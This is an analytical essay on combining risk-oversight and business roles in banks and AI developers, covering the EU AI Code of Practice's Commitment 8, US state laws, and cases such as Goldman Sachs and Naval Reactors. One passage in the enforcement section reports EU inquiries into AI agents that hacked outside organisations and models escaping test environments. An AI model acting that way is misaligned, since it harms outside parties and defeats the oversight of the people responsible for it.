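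Supervisors have usually been strict with the largest banks. When the OCC adopted its guidelines in 2014, it reasoned that large, complex institutions can seriously damage markets and the economy and therefore need stricter supervision. In December 2025 it proposed raising the threshold from $50 billion in assets to $700 billion, while keeping the power to include a smaller bank that is highly complex or unusually risky (OCC, 2025). According to KPMG's *OCC Heightened Standards* (2026), this would cut the number of covered banks from 38 to 8. The agency said it aimed to reduce the burden and refocus on the banks that pose "the greatest risk to the banking system" (quoted in Mendez, 2025, *OCC OKs Heightened Standards For Large Insured National Banks*). According to Mondaq, it also asked whether banks should have more flexibility over the roles of the three lines.

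Anyone assessing an American bank between those two thresholds should check whether the OCC has adopted the change. Even if it has, the case for combining posts would not be much stronger, because the usual excuse for dual-hatting is that a bank cannot afford two people, which is not true of a bank with $600 billion in assets.

The IIF makes a better point when it says that mandating roles alone is unlikely to improve risk management much. A bank can appoint a separate CRO whom everyone ignores. The IIF suggests asking when the CRO's opinion last stopped something material or changed a core decision, and many separate CROs might struggle to answer. A CFO who is also the CRO would find it harder, because they would have to name a time they stopped one of their own plans, and there may be nobody else who could confirm it.

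## What AI rules and standards ask for

For AI developers, the nearest equivalent to the Basel Committee's ban on dual-hatting is in a voluntary code of practice that the European Commission (2025) published for companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The code's Safety and Security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which carry "systemic risk" under the EU's AI Act (roughly, the potential to cause harm on a very large scale). The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to comply, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

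Commitment 8 of the chapter divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The table shows the arrangement for large companies.

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it | May the holder also run research or products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Overseeing how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body | Not addressed |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives such as the head of research or head of product | Yes, by design |
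| Support and monitoring | Helping and checking the risk owners, and conducting risk assessments | At least one senior executive, such as a CRO | No |
| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole process is adequate | Someone such as the head of internal audit | Not addressed |

Suppose a company wants to release a model that might help a novice make a biological weapon. The head of research is responsible for reducing that risk. A different executive runs the risk assessment and checks the head of research's work. A board committee oversees them both, and the auditors tell the board whether the process works well.

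This is the three lines model with the board added. When Schuett published his plan for using the model in AI companies in 2022, he had found no earlier concrete plan. The Code follows his plan closely, and both use the phrase "cascading responsibility structure" for how executives pass parts of the job down to managers. The Code may be based on Schuett's paper or on the banking practice behind it.

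Schuett wanted the chief risk officer to be the single point of accountability for the risk management process. He advised against giving second-line duties to a company's technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely think of themselves as responsible for risk management. But he accepted that a medium-sized laboratory without a risk team could give the work to people in other teams, which left some room for combined jobs.

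### The rule on combined roles

The "No" in the table is based on a single sentence, under which the executive in charge of support and monitoring "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" where those activities may produce systemic risk. The text gives research and product development as examples of these activities.

"Must not" is firmer than the Basel Committee's "in principle", but it is not an outright ban on combining the roles. The Code requires a company to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits its structure. It then lists arrangements for doing so, including this separation of roles. A company that adopts them all, "as appropriate for the systemic risks stemming from their models", is presumed to have met the requirement. A company whose chief science officer also does the monitoring loses that presumption. It might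 still comply, but it would have to persuade the regulator that its own arrangement is clear and suitable.

Small and medium-sized companies, and the slightly larger companies the EU calls small mid-caps, face lighter requirements. They need one person in senior management to support and monitor the risk work, and that person may also run research. The Basel Committee's exception for small banks is stricter because it requires the combined roles to be compatible.

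The ban is also narrower than the Basel Committee's, perhaps unintentionally. A CFO could serve as an AI company's CRO under this wording, because finance is not an activity that produces systemic risk. But the CFO would still have revenue targets, and holding back a model for three months would make those targets harder to meet. The Code addresses such interests only in a passage on risk culture, which includes suitable incentives and "sufficient independence" for staff who assess risk among its examples of a healthy culture. Like European data protection law, the Code is stricter about people reviewing their own work than about people having a personal interest in the outcome.

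Commitment 8 also does not give the monitoring executive a veto. A company could appoint a separate CRO with plenty of staff and computing power, as the Code requires, and then let the chief executive and the head of research release a model over the CRO's objection.

How the rule applies to Anthropic depends on which responsibility its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) holds. If the RSO is a risk owner, a chief science officer is a natural choice, provided that another executive does the monitoring. If the RSO is the monitor, Anthropic loses the presumption while the same person is responsible for research. The RSO's job includes both kinds of work, so a lawyer could probably argue for either reading.

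The regulator can find out which reading a company has adopted. A signatory's safety framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk, must describe how it allocates these responsibilities. The company must also report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, on how it decided to go ahead with each model and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The AI Office normally receives these reports without redactions. The public may see only a summary, so an outside assessor should ask the company for the full version.

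### Signatures and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so Commitment 8 covers it too. Meta is not on the list.

Signing the Code creates no new legal duty. The AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and following the Code is one accepted way to show that they do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the Code. Other developers must show compliance another way, for example by analysing the gaps between their own measures and the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. A signatory may withdraw at any time.

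A company that wanted to keep a combined role could leave the Code, but it would gain little. It would still have to explain to the AI Office why its arrangement was good enough, and the Code would be the obvious standard of comparison.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these obligations since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk, or have a model withdrawn from the market. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. But the Commission describes technical discussions with companies as its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when those discussions are not enough. A dispute over an executive's dual role would probably start in such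 a discussion, and might well end there.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk obligations. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission sent requests to more than 30 companies on 1 September.

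So far the best-known inquiries concern accidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that by late November the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their risk assessment and safety practices in response. Answers to the second question could easily involve who reviews whose work, but no public account mentions a case about Commitment 8.

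The AI Office may also have too few staff to pursue one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation from the non-profit Pour Demain for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. But checking whether one executive holds two jobs takes far less expertise than testing a model for dangerous abilities, and a junior official could start with an organisation chart.

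### American state laws and federal bills

California and New York require developers to describe their internal governance but do not regulate who holds which post. California's law, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both laws apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must include the internal governance practices that support it (Pozza, Scott and White, *The RAISE Act*, 2026).

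The official text from the New York State Senate requires a developer to publish, implement and comply with its framework, which makes the company's own promises enforceable. If the framework names the chief science officer as the person who approves releases, and that officer does so, the company has kept its promise. If the company promises that its safety officer will have no product duties and then puts that officer in charge of a product launch, it may face a penalty. A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should promise as little as possible in its framework about who does what.

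New York's law originally went further. The version that the governor signed in December 2025 would have required large developers to designate senior compliance personnel and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments signed in March 2026 removed all of these provisions, according to Cooley. The designation requirement would not necessarily have prevented dual-hatting, since a company could have designated its head of research. An annual audit might have made the overlap harder to ignore.

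Some of what remains is still useful for assessing combined roles:

- In New York, large developers must give the regulator a statement that identifies certain beneficial owners. This could help the regulator see whether the person judging a model's safety also owns a large part of the company.
- The New York regulator is a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It can make further rules on reporting and publication, and could presumably use them to ask which other posts a safety officer holds.
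- California requires large developers to keep an anonymous internal reporting process and protects covered employees from retaliation. This matters more under a combined role, because a researcher might otherwise have to take a safety concern about a project to the executive who runs it. New York dropped its own whistleblower section.

The penalties are small by European standards. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

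Several federal proposals could change these requirements, but none has become law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, a bill from June that would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind and freeze state laws on AI development for three years. The audits would add an external third line of defense, but the freeze might suspend state requirements to describe internal governance. Mills reports that in September, Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has her own framework for catastrophic risks.

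Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill, which Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Anthropic promised to revise its draft after safety advocates objected, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The public debate over these bills has been about audits, penalties, state laws and the government's power to stop a release, with hardly any mention of combined roles. Before relying on one of the bills, it is worth checking its current text for rules on internal roles.

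### What companies have put in writing

Both the EU and the American states rely on companies' own frameworks. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 of these frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

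One criterion was whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75% because its framework describes a similar position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role. The other eight companies evidently scored zero. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on whether they involve internal audit.

Anthropic's 75% needs careful interpretation, since even a detailed description leaves it unclear whether the RSO belongs to the first line or the second. Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores measure whether commitments are present, not how good they are, and that documented commitments may not reflect practice. The zeros need the same care, because a company that scores zero may have a capable risk executive whom its framework never mentions, or it may have no such officer and so no dual-hatting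 in that role.

Governance also had the most room for improvement. A company that matched the best competitor's score on each governance criterion would get 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be easier to improve than risk analysis because other industries have already worked out how to do it. Many of the criteria include practices that had broad support in a 2023 expert survey led by Schuett. That support makes the practices harder to dismiss, but it isn't evidence that they prevent accidents.

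The most useful finding for an assessor may be that most companies' frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as important as pausing development, and often leave it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. An assessor reading such a framework cannot tell whether the person who wants to release a model is also the only person who can stop it.

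## What a firm gains by combining the roles

Supporters of combined roles can make four arguments for letting the same person push for a release and decide whether it goes ahead, although a company that does this looks badly organised. The first is that this person can also stop the release, and nobody is likely to overrule them (authority). The others are that the executive knows the technology best (expertise), that a separate risk officer makes everyone else careless (ownership), and that a small firm can't fill two posts (cost).

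### Authority

The argument from authority rests on the assumptions that a warning is useless unless someone acts on it and that business heads listen more readily to a CFO or a founder than to a risk specialist. Some practitioners would accept both points. An industry consultant told Banking Dive that a CRO has to lead through influence and will not always win. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) notes that JPMorgan Chase had a CRO and a board risk committee when a flawed trading strategy lost it $6 billion in 2012.

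The usual example in favour of the argument is Goldman Sachs in December 2006. David Viniar had been its CFO since 1999, and was responsible both for financing the firm and for risk management. Goldman owned more mortgage investments than it had bet against, so falling prices would cost it money. That month the mortgage business lost money ten days in a row, according to Hinkley (2010), in *Interview of Craig Broderick, Chief Risk Officer*, a memo written for the official inquiry into the financial crisis. (The memo misdates the episode by a year.)

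None of the losses had to be alarming on its own. The desk's average value at risk, the most it expected to lose on 19 days out of 20, was only about $12 million to $13 million. But if gains and losses had been equally likely each day, ten straight losses would have had about a one in a thousand chance of happening.

David Viniar, who read Goldman's profit-and-loss figures every day, called a meeting. According to *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, mortgage traders and their bosses debated the positions with staff from the independent control and risk groups. They couldn't agree on where the market was going, but they decided to get "closer to home", meaning to cut the exposure. The subcommittee later published an internal email about the meeting that contains the line "let's be aggressive distributing things". Goldman sold some positions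 and hedged others during 2007. Its net revenues from residential mortgages were slightly positive that year and negative over 2007 and 2008 together, but small compared with the firm's total.

Viniar's rank must have made the meeting easier to call and its decision harder to ignore, but he attributes the outcome to the practice of valuing every position at its current market price every day. Hinkley reports that nearly 5,000 controllers, independent of the traders, were responsible for those prices. A CFO with the same two jobs at a bank where traders valued their own positions might never have seen ten losses in a row.

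The subcommittee's report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, describes other senior executives at Goldman who were also worried. They thought the subprime market would probably get much worse and wanted the firm to prepare. The same authority did not work everywhere. Broderick, the firm's CRO from 2007, told the inquiry that Goldman had less success with leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. Goldman still held a lot of that risk in December 2007, when Viniar had held both jobs for years.

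Cutting the mortgage position was also an easy test of a CFO's restraint. Broderick recalled that people at the meeting saw mortgages as a low-margin business that didn't justify much risk, so Viniar gave up little profit. The Senate panel concluded that Goldman later profited by betting billions against subprime mortgages and deceived investors, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate panel concludes Goldman Sachs profited from financial crisis*. Goldman disputed many of the findings, and Viniar denies that it was betting on a crash. On either account, caution was good for the firm. A harder test would be a CFO who cuts the position that is earning most of the year's profit, or a founder who delays a profitable AI model because of risks that would fall mostly on strangers.

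An executive with the authority to cut a position over everyone's objections can also use that authority to keep it. A separate risk officer can have authority too, if senior managers back them. Broderick said that appeals to a higher level against cautious decisions at Goldman were unlikely to succeed. If that is accurate, Goldman had given its risk staff power without giving them business targets.

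Warren Buffett, who ran the conglomerate Berkshire Hathaway, went further than most supporters of the argument. In a letter to shareholders quoted by Governance Intelligence, he wrote that a chief executive "must not delegate risk control" and that any trouble at Berkshire would be his fault, not that of a risk committee or CRO. This is a good rule for assigning blame, but it doesn't settle who should be CRO, because a chief executive can accept the blame for a bad decision and still employ someone to argue against it beforehand.

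### Expertise

People who build something often see its faults first. Suppose an AI model gets a reassuringly low score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The scientist who directed its training may know that engineers removed a few textbooks from the training data, and that a user could paste those textbooks into a prompt. A risk officer who sees only the test score might not think to ask what was removed.

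In finance, Broderick similarly told the inquiry that traders at some firms knew their derivatives carried extra risk, but could ignore it because the controllers and risk managers were unaware of it. This supports the argument that people in the business know more about its risks, but these traders carried on trading despite what they knew. Had one of them been put in charge of risk, the risk manager would have known about the problem but still had a trader's reason to ignore it.

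A firm can also bring the knowledge to its risk staff. Goldman regularly moved people between trading and risk management, which Broderick said made both groups more credible. It also hired well-known risk specialists after unexpectedly large trading losses in 1994. An AI company could do the same by moving a few researchers to its risk team for two years, or by paying outside scientists to examine a model before release. These people need access to the training records and the engineers. They should report to the risk officer, because a review by experts who report to the scientist whose model they are examining is not independent.

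An adviser's knowledge can go out of date. A trader who moved to the risk department three years ago may not understand this year's products, and AI changes faster than mortgage trading. Someone also has to decide which adviser to believe. In a very new field, the only people able to judge the evidence may all be working on the product, and in that case there is quite a strong argument for letting one of them decide.

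Even then, one expert may not be enough. In August 2007, two of Goldman's risk models conflicted on whether their results implied that the firm would gain or lose if mortgage prices fell. Broderick praised an email from a colleague, Robert Berry, that described the confusion, because it showed how hard the question was. An executive with both jobs could have privately chosen the model they trusted, perhaps correctly, but nobody else would have learned that the models conflicted.

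### Ownership

The ownership argument for combining the roles is that the person who takes risks should be responsible for them. If a firm appoints someone else to look after risk, other managers may decide that it is no longer their problem.

The main evidence comes from *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017), which studied the derivatives holdings of the 157 largest American banks from 1995 to 2010. Many of these banks appointed CROs in the early 2000s, partly to show they were complying with new laws. According to a summary from the University of Toronto, where Pernell works, banks with a CRO were "substantially more likely" to use the riskiest kinds of derivative: credit derivatives, swaps and options traded privately between two parties. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer. The summary gives no figure for "substantially".

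The comparison with futures and forwards makes the finding more convincing. If banks with CROs had been expanding all their derivatives business, they would probably have used more of the safe kinds too.

Pernell and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is the ownership argument, here called "organizational licensing", that appointing a CRO leads trading-desk managers to police their own behaviour less. The other is that CROs favoured the new derivatives. Risk managers had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, and won it back by promising to maximise "risk-adjusted returns", meaning profit after allowing for the risk taken, which in practice could mean using risk limits in full.

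Neither explanation is certain, since the banks chose whether to appoint a CRO. A bank that planned to trade more credit derivatives might well have hired a CRO first. Pernell also calls Canada a puzzle, because many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis and had far less trouble with derivatives.

A later working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, largely avoids the problem that banks choose their own oversight arrangements. The Dodd-Frank Act required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a CRO as well, so some banks had to add them whether they wanted to or not. The paper found that neither a CRO nor a risk committee had a causal effect on bank risk. This result fits neither the view that CROs make banks safer nor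 the ownership argument, which predicts that risk should have risen. One possible reason risk did not rise is that closer supervision after the crisis left banks less freedom to become careless.

Even if licensing is real, it does little to support making a CFO the CRO as well. The study compared banks that had a CRO with banks that didn't, and did not compare separate CROs with combined ones. To a manager on the trading desk, a CFO with the CRO title is still someone else looking after risk, so the manager has the same excuse to relax. The explanation based on the CROs' own aims is a reason not to combine the posts. These CROs apparently did harm because they had started to think like people with profit targets, which a CFO already has.

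The argument works better for the person who runs the risky activity. A head of research who also judges the safety of the resulting models can't assume that someone else is checking them. But a firm can get much of that benefit by holding research heads accountable for the risks of their own work, as the three lines model already requires, while still having someone else review it.

Owning much of the company may also make a founder more careful about risk. Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017), a software vendor's blog post, quotes an article in which Pernell and colleagues report that chief executives with a lot of company stock restrained the CRO's push for risky derivatives. Chief executives with more performance pay, such as large cash bonuses, did the opposite. A founder whose fortune is in the company has a strong reason to avoid ruining it, but less reason to worry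 about harm that the company would never have to pay for.

### Cost

People who argue from cost, unlike those who make the other three arguments, accept that two people would be better. They claim only that the firm can't justify or find a second person. Proportionality rules allow some small banks to combine the roles for this reason.

If a separate CRO cost the European bank with €900 million in assets, 90 employees and €25 million in net turnover €250,000 a year including support, that would be 1% of its turnover. The post would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of €2.5 million every ten years. That is less than 0.3% of the bank's assets, and a single large property loan could lose that much. But the CRO would have to be good enough to spot the bad loan, and a small bank far from a financial centre may find no such candidate and spend the same money on one who prevents no losses.

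There may also be too little work to justify a separate chief risk officer (CRO). In American Banker's *Does Every Bank Need a Chief Risk Officer?*, Nancy Foster, the CRO of a bank with $2.4 billion in assets, said she didn't think the post was absolutely necessary if a bank had a suitable governance structure and its executives communicated well. Foster also chaired the Risk Management Association, so she had no obvious reason to understate the job's importance.

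Her comment also points to the argument's weakness: a bank that can't afford a CRO doesn't have to give the whole job to the CFO. The article describes banks that manage risk by committee. On a committee with the heads of lending and compliance, the CFO has one vote and has to explain the bond purchase to people who didn't propose it. A bank short of money may need one person to do two jobs, but that is rarely a reason to choose the CFO over, say, the head of compliance.

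Combining the roles to save money is riskier for AI developers, because a company's headcount is a poor guide to how much damage its product could do. A bank with 90 employees can lose only a limited amount of other people's money, but an AI laboratory of the same size might train a model that helps someone make a weapon. A risk officer's salary would also probably be far less than what the laboratory spends on computing.

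### Naval Reactors

The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, known as Naval Reactors, is a better example for supporters of combined roles than Goldman. Admiral Hyman Rickover led it from its creation in 1948 until January 1982. The programme designs, builds and maintains the reactors that power submarines and aircraft carriers, and is also responsible for the reactors' safety. According to *History of Naval Reactors*, President Reagan signed an executive order preserving this arrangement the day after Rickover retired.

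NASA (2003) studied the programme to learn from it. By then Naval Reactors had developed 27 reactor designs, put reactors into 210 ships and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation without a reactor accident. If accidents had happened at an average rate of one per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of having none in 5,400 would have been less than 1 in 200, so luck is a poor explanation. Officials from the programme helped write and check NASA's account of how the programme works, so it may be flattering, but a serious reactor accident would have been hard to hide.

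The director had the final word on technical disputes, including those about safety. But an engineer who wanted to approve a change first had to send a letter to every interested technical section. Each reviewer checked the proposal from their own discipline's point of view and then as a whole. Anyone who still disagreed after discussion wrote a dissent, and the director considered it along with the letter. He also received a pink copy of every letter when an engineer first wrote it, and could put the letter on hold.

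At Naval Reactors, one of about 25 section heads was in charge of reactor safety and analysis. This person ran no reactor system, so had less reason to trade safety for cost. The safety section could not veto decisions, but it reviewed them as an equal of the other sections. Naval Reactors therefore combined the roles at the top but kept a separate reviewer underneath, which is closer to having a CRO who reports to the CFO than to having a CFO and no CRO. Goldman also had separate risk staff under Viniar.

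Several other conditions may explain the record. The table compares them with what a company can usually offer.

| Condition | At Naval Reactors | At a company with a combined role |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interest | No profits to earn; the main contractors received a fixed fee and no bonuses | Pay or shares usually rise with the business |
| Time in the post | Eight years for directors after Rickover, who served 34 | A founder may stay for decades; a CFO may leave before the losses appear |
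| Technical knowledge | Every manager, even the head of public communications, had technical training | Likely for a scientist who judges AI models, less certain for a CFO who judges loans |
| Disagreement | Engineers recorded dissents in writing, and managers had to look for opposing views | Varies, and the executive can often discourage it |
| Outside review | The civilian nuclear regulator and its advisory committee reviewed new designs | Bank supervisors do this for banks; for AI companies it is much newer |
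| Room for error | Large safety margins, and time for operators to react | Little in a market panic, or after a model's weights leak |

Long tenure matters because a director who approves a cheap valve may still be in the job when it fails. The fixed fees mattered because a contractor couldn't earn a bonus by finishing early and skipping a test. Nobody can say how much each condition contributed, because Naval Reactors is a single case and had all of them at once.

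The study found that Naval Reactors was organised more like NASA's Space Shuttle programme than like SUBSAFE, the Navy's programme to keep submarines from flooding and make sure they can surface again. Managers in both Naval Reactors and the Shuttle programme settled most safety disputes within their own chain of command. Yet the Shuttle programme had lost Columbia and its crew a few months before NASA published the study. Combining the roles can't be what made the reactors safe if a programme with a similar structure had a very different result. NASA also pointed to differences between the machines, since a Shuttle failure left much less time to react.

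SUBSAFE separates the roles. Its programme managers choose among options that a separate technical authority considers acceptable, and they need its agreement to depart from the requirements. Sullivan (2003), the admiral who held that authority, described the arrangement to a congressional committee. NASA's study that year regarded both SUBSAFE and Naval Reactors as high-reliability programmes, so the Navy had evidently run dangerous technology well both with the roles separated and with them combined.

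NASA's team proposed that its own agency consider stronger independent engineering and safety organisations, with a larger part in critical decisions. It did not suggest giving programme managers more control over safety. A company that cites Rickover in support of a combined role would have to explain why it could copy him more easily than NASA could, even though it pays its executives in shares.

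## What a firm loses by combining the roles

Even an honest and capable executive will probably do the risk job worse if they also run a business. Bonuses draw attention away from risk work, one person has little reason to look for evidence on both sides of a question, and people who have argued for a plan find it hard to judge it fairly.

### Attention follows pay

Suppose a bank's CFO is also its CRO, gets a bonus of 1% of profit, and has ten free hours before the end of the year. Renegotiating a loan in that time would add $2 million to profit and $20,000 to the bonus. Working on the stress test instead would give a one-in-ten chance of finding and fixing a weakness that would otherwise cost the bank $50 million. The stress test is worth more to the bank, $5 million on average, but it adds nothing to this year's bonus.

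Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled the general form of this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their model, a worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some tasks better than others. A bonus for one task makes the worker try harder at it, but it also means that the worker gives up some of the bonus by spending time on anything else. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time teaching creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. In the simplest version, where an hour spent on one task is an hour taken from the other, any bonus for the measured task reduces effort on the unmeasured one to zero.

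Real people are less extreme, but the model suggests two remedies. The first is a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it among tasks as the employer asks. A bank could pay its CFO–CRO this way, but it would lose whatever extra profit the bonus produced.

The second remedy is to split the work, giving one person the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong bonuses, and another person the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker ones. In the model, this is better even if the two people are equally able. The jobs of CFO and CRO differ more than most pairs of executive jobs in how easily a board can measure them. A CFO's results appear in the accounts every quarter, but a CRO who prevents a loss can seldom prove that it would have happened.

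Some evidence from other industries fits the theory. In American fast-food chains, franchisees kept at least 90% of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain that a hired manager with a sales bonus might neglect the restaurant's long-term value, which a franchisee has reason to protect. But fast food is very different from banking, and other theories might also explain the difference in pay.

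The model also assumes that an employer can divide tasks freely, which its creators warn is often untrue. An AI company can't have one team train a system and leave all of its safety to another, because many safety choices are part of the training. It can still ask someone else to judge the finished system. A more serious problem is that the simplest version of the model ignores how doing one task can make another easier. A CFO who wrote the funding plan needs less time to test it, which weakens the case for splitting the work.

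### What a shareholding changes

Owning shares solves only part of the problem. A disaster next year would reduce the shares' value even if it didn't affect this year's bonus, and in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an asset's owner may even look after it too cautiously. But a shareholder bears only the losses that reach the company.

A hypothetical AI company is worth $900 billion, and its safety officer must decide whether to delay a new model. The delay would cost 1% of the company's value, or $9 billion, and would remove the risk of an accident. The accident would do $5 trillion of harm in total and halve the share price.

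Society gains from the delay if the chance of an accident is above 0.18%, since 0.18% of $5 trillion is $9 billion. An officer who owns 1% of the shares would lose $90 million from the delay and $4.5 billion from the accident, so the officer gains from the delay only if the chance is above 2%. If the chance is 1%, releasing the model without the delay would save $9 billion but cause an average of $50 billion in harm. The officer would save $90 million and lose an average of $45 million.

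The officer's 2% threshold doesn't depend on the size of the holding. An officer with 0.01% of the shares would lose $900,000 from the delay and $45 million from the accident, which gives the same threshold. Selling most of the shares might still help, because it's easier to follow one's conscience when it costs $900,000 than when it costs $90 million. If the delay only halved the chance of an accident, the thresholds would double, to 0.36% for society and 4% for the officer.

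A stake gives some reason for caution. Above 2%, this officer would want the delay out of self-interest alone, while an executive with no shares and a bonus for releasing on time might not. Someone with nearly all their wealth in the company may also fear losing half of it more than these averages suggest. But large stakes are not a reliable protection. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2008), in *Collective Delusion in Risk Management*, note that managers at the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, which both failed in 2008, owned millions of dollars of their banks' shares.

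An officer with a salary and no shares instead fears losing the job. Suppose that dismissal would cost the officer $1 million, that insisting on a delay has a 10% chance of getting the officer dismissed, and that an accident certainly would. Insisting then costs the officer $100,000 on average, so it is worth it to the officer only if the chance of an accident is above 10%. With these numbers, the salaried officer has less reason to be cautious than the shareholder.

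If the chance of dismissal for insisting on a delay were only 0.1%, the officer's threshold would also fall to 0.1%. That is below society's threshold, so the officer might delay slightly too often. A company that replaces a shareholding founder with a salaried officer may therefore gain nothing unless it also makes the officer hard to dismiss. The EU does this for the heads of banks' control functions by requiring the board's prior agreement to their dismissal.

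### Looking for evidence on both sides

A board deciding whether a risk limit is right needs evidence for raising it and evidence for lowering it. One impartial person may have too little incentive to look for both. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave this as a reason to use two people who each argue for one side, as a court hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer.

A small numerical version of their model shows why. Suppose a bank's board can raise its $300 million limit on bond losses, lower it or leave it alone. One search might produce evidence for raising the limit, and another for lowering it. Each search takes $10,000 worth of the searcher's effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The board changes the limit if it receives evidence on only one side, and otherwise leaves it alone.

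The board can't tell how hard anyone looked, so it can base pay only on its final decision. Paying for an unchanged limit would be unwise, because the limit also stays the same when nobody does any work. So the board promises a reward if the limit changes.

A single searcher who does one search has a 40% chance of the reward. Doing both searches raises the chance to only 48%, because evidence on one side sometimes cancels out evidence on the other. The second search adds eight percentage points, so the reward must be at least $125,000 to justify the $10,000 of effort it takes. At that minimum, the board pays an average of $60,000 for $20,000 of work.

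With two searchers, the board can promise to reward one if it raises the limit and the other if it lowers it. Each has a 24% chance of finding evidence while the other finds none, so a reward of about $41,700 is enough. On average, the board pays them $20,000 in total.

| Chance that each search succeeds | Chance that the limit changes after one search | Chance that it changes after both | Average cost of both searches by one person | Average cost of both searches by two people |
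|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | About $21,100 | $20,000 |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | No reward is high enough | $20,000 |

A single searcher stops after the first search when evidence is easy to find, because a second search would reduce the chance of a reward. When evidence is rare, findings for the two sides rarely cancel out, and paying one person to do both searches costs little more than paying two people. The argument for separating the roles is therefore stronger for a familiar question, such as how much a rise in interest rates would cost the bank, than for a flaw that almost nobody would find.

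A CFO who is also the CRO has even less reason to look for evidence on both sides than the impartial person in the model. Their bonus may rise if the board raises the limit but not if the board lowers it, so they have no financial reason to look for evidence in favor of lowering it. A separate CRO can concentrate on the case for lowering the limit, because the treasurer will gladly make the case for raising it.

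*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) assumes that the board can see the evidence but can't write a contract that depends on it, that nobody can forge or hide evidence, that searchers care only about their average reward, and that the board can't fine them. Several of these assumptions often fail in practice.

If the board could pay directly for evidence, $25,000 for each piece would persuade one person to do both searches, at the same average cost as two advocates. An executive with a reputation for thoroughness is partly rewarded this way, because colleagues remember good work even when it doesn't change the decision. However, *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper that allows payment for information, finds that partisan experts cost less than impartial ones.

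Hiding evidence causes trouble under either arrangement. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, a single searcher who can hide evidence will do both searches after all, because the second search improves the chance of finding something to show. But 36% of the time they will find evidence on both sides and show the board only one side. Advocates can hide evidence too. The treasurer, for example, might find a reason to lower the limit and keep quiet. A CRO therefore needs to see the treasury's data and not just its proposal.

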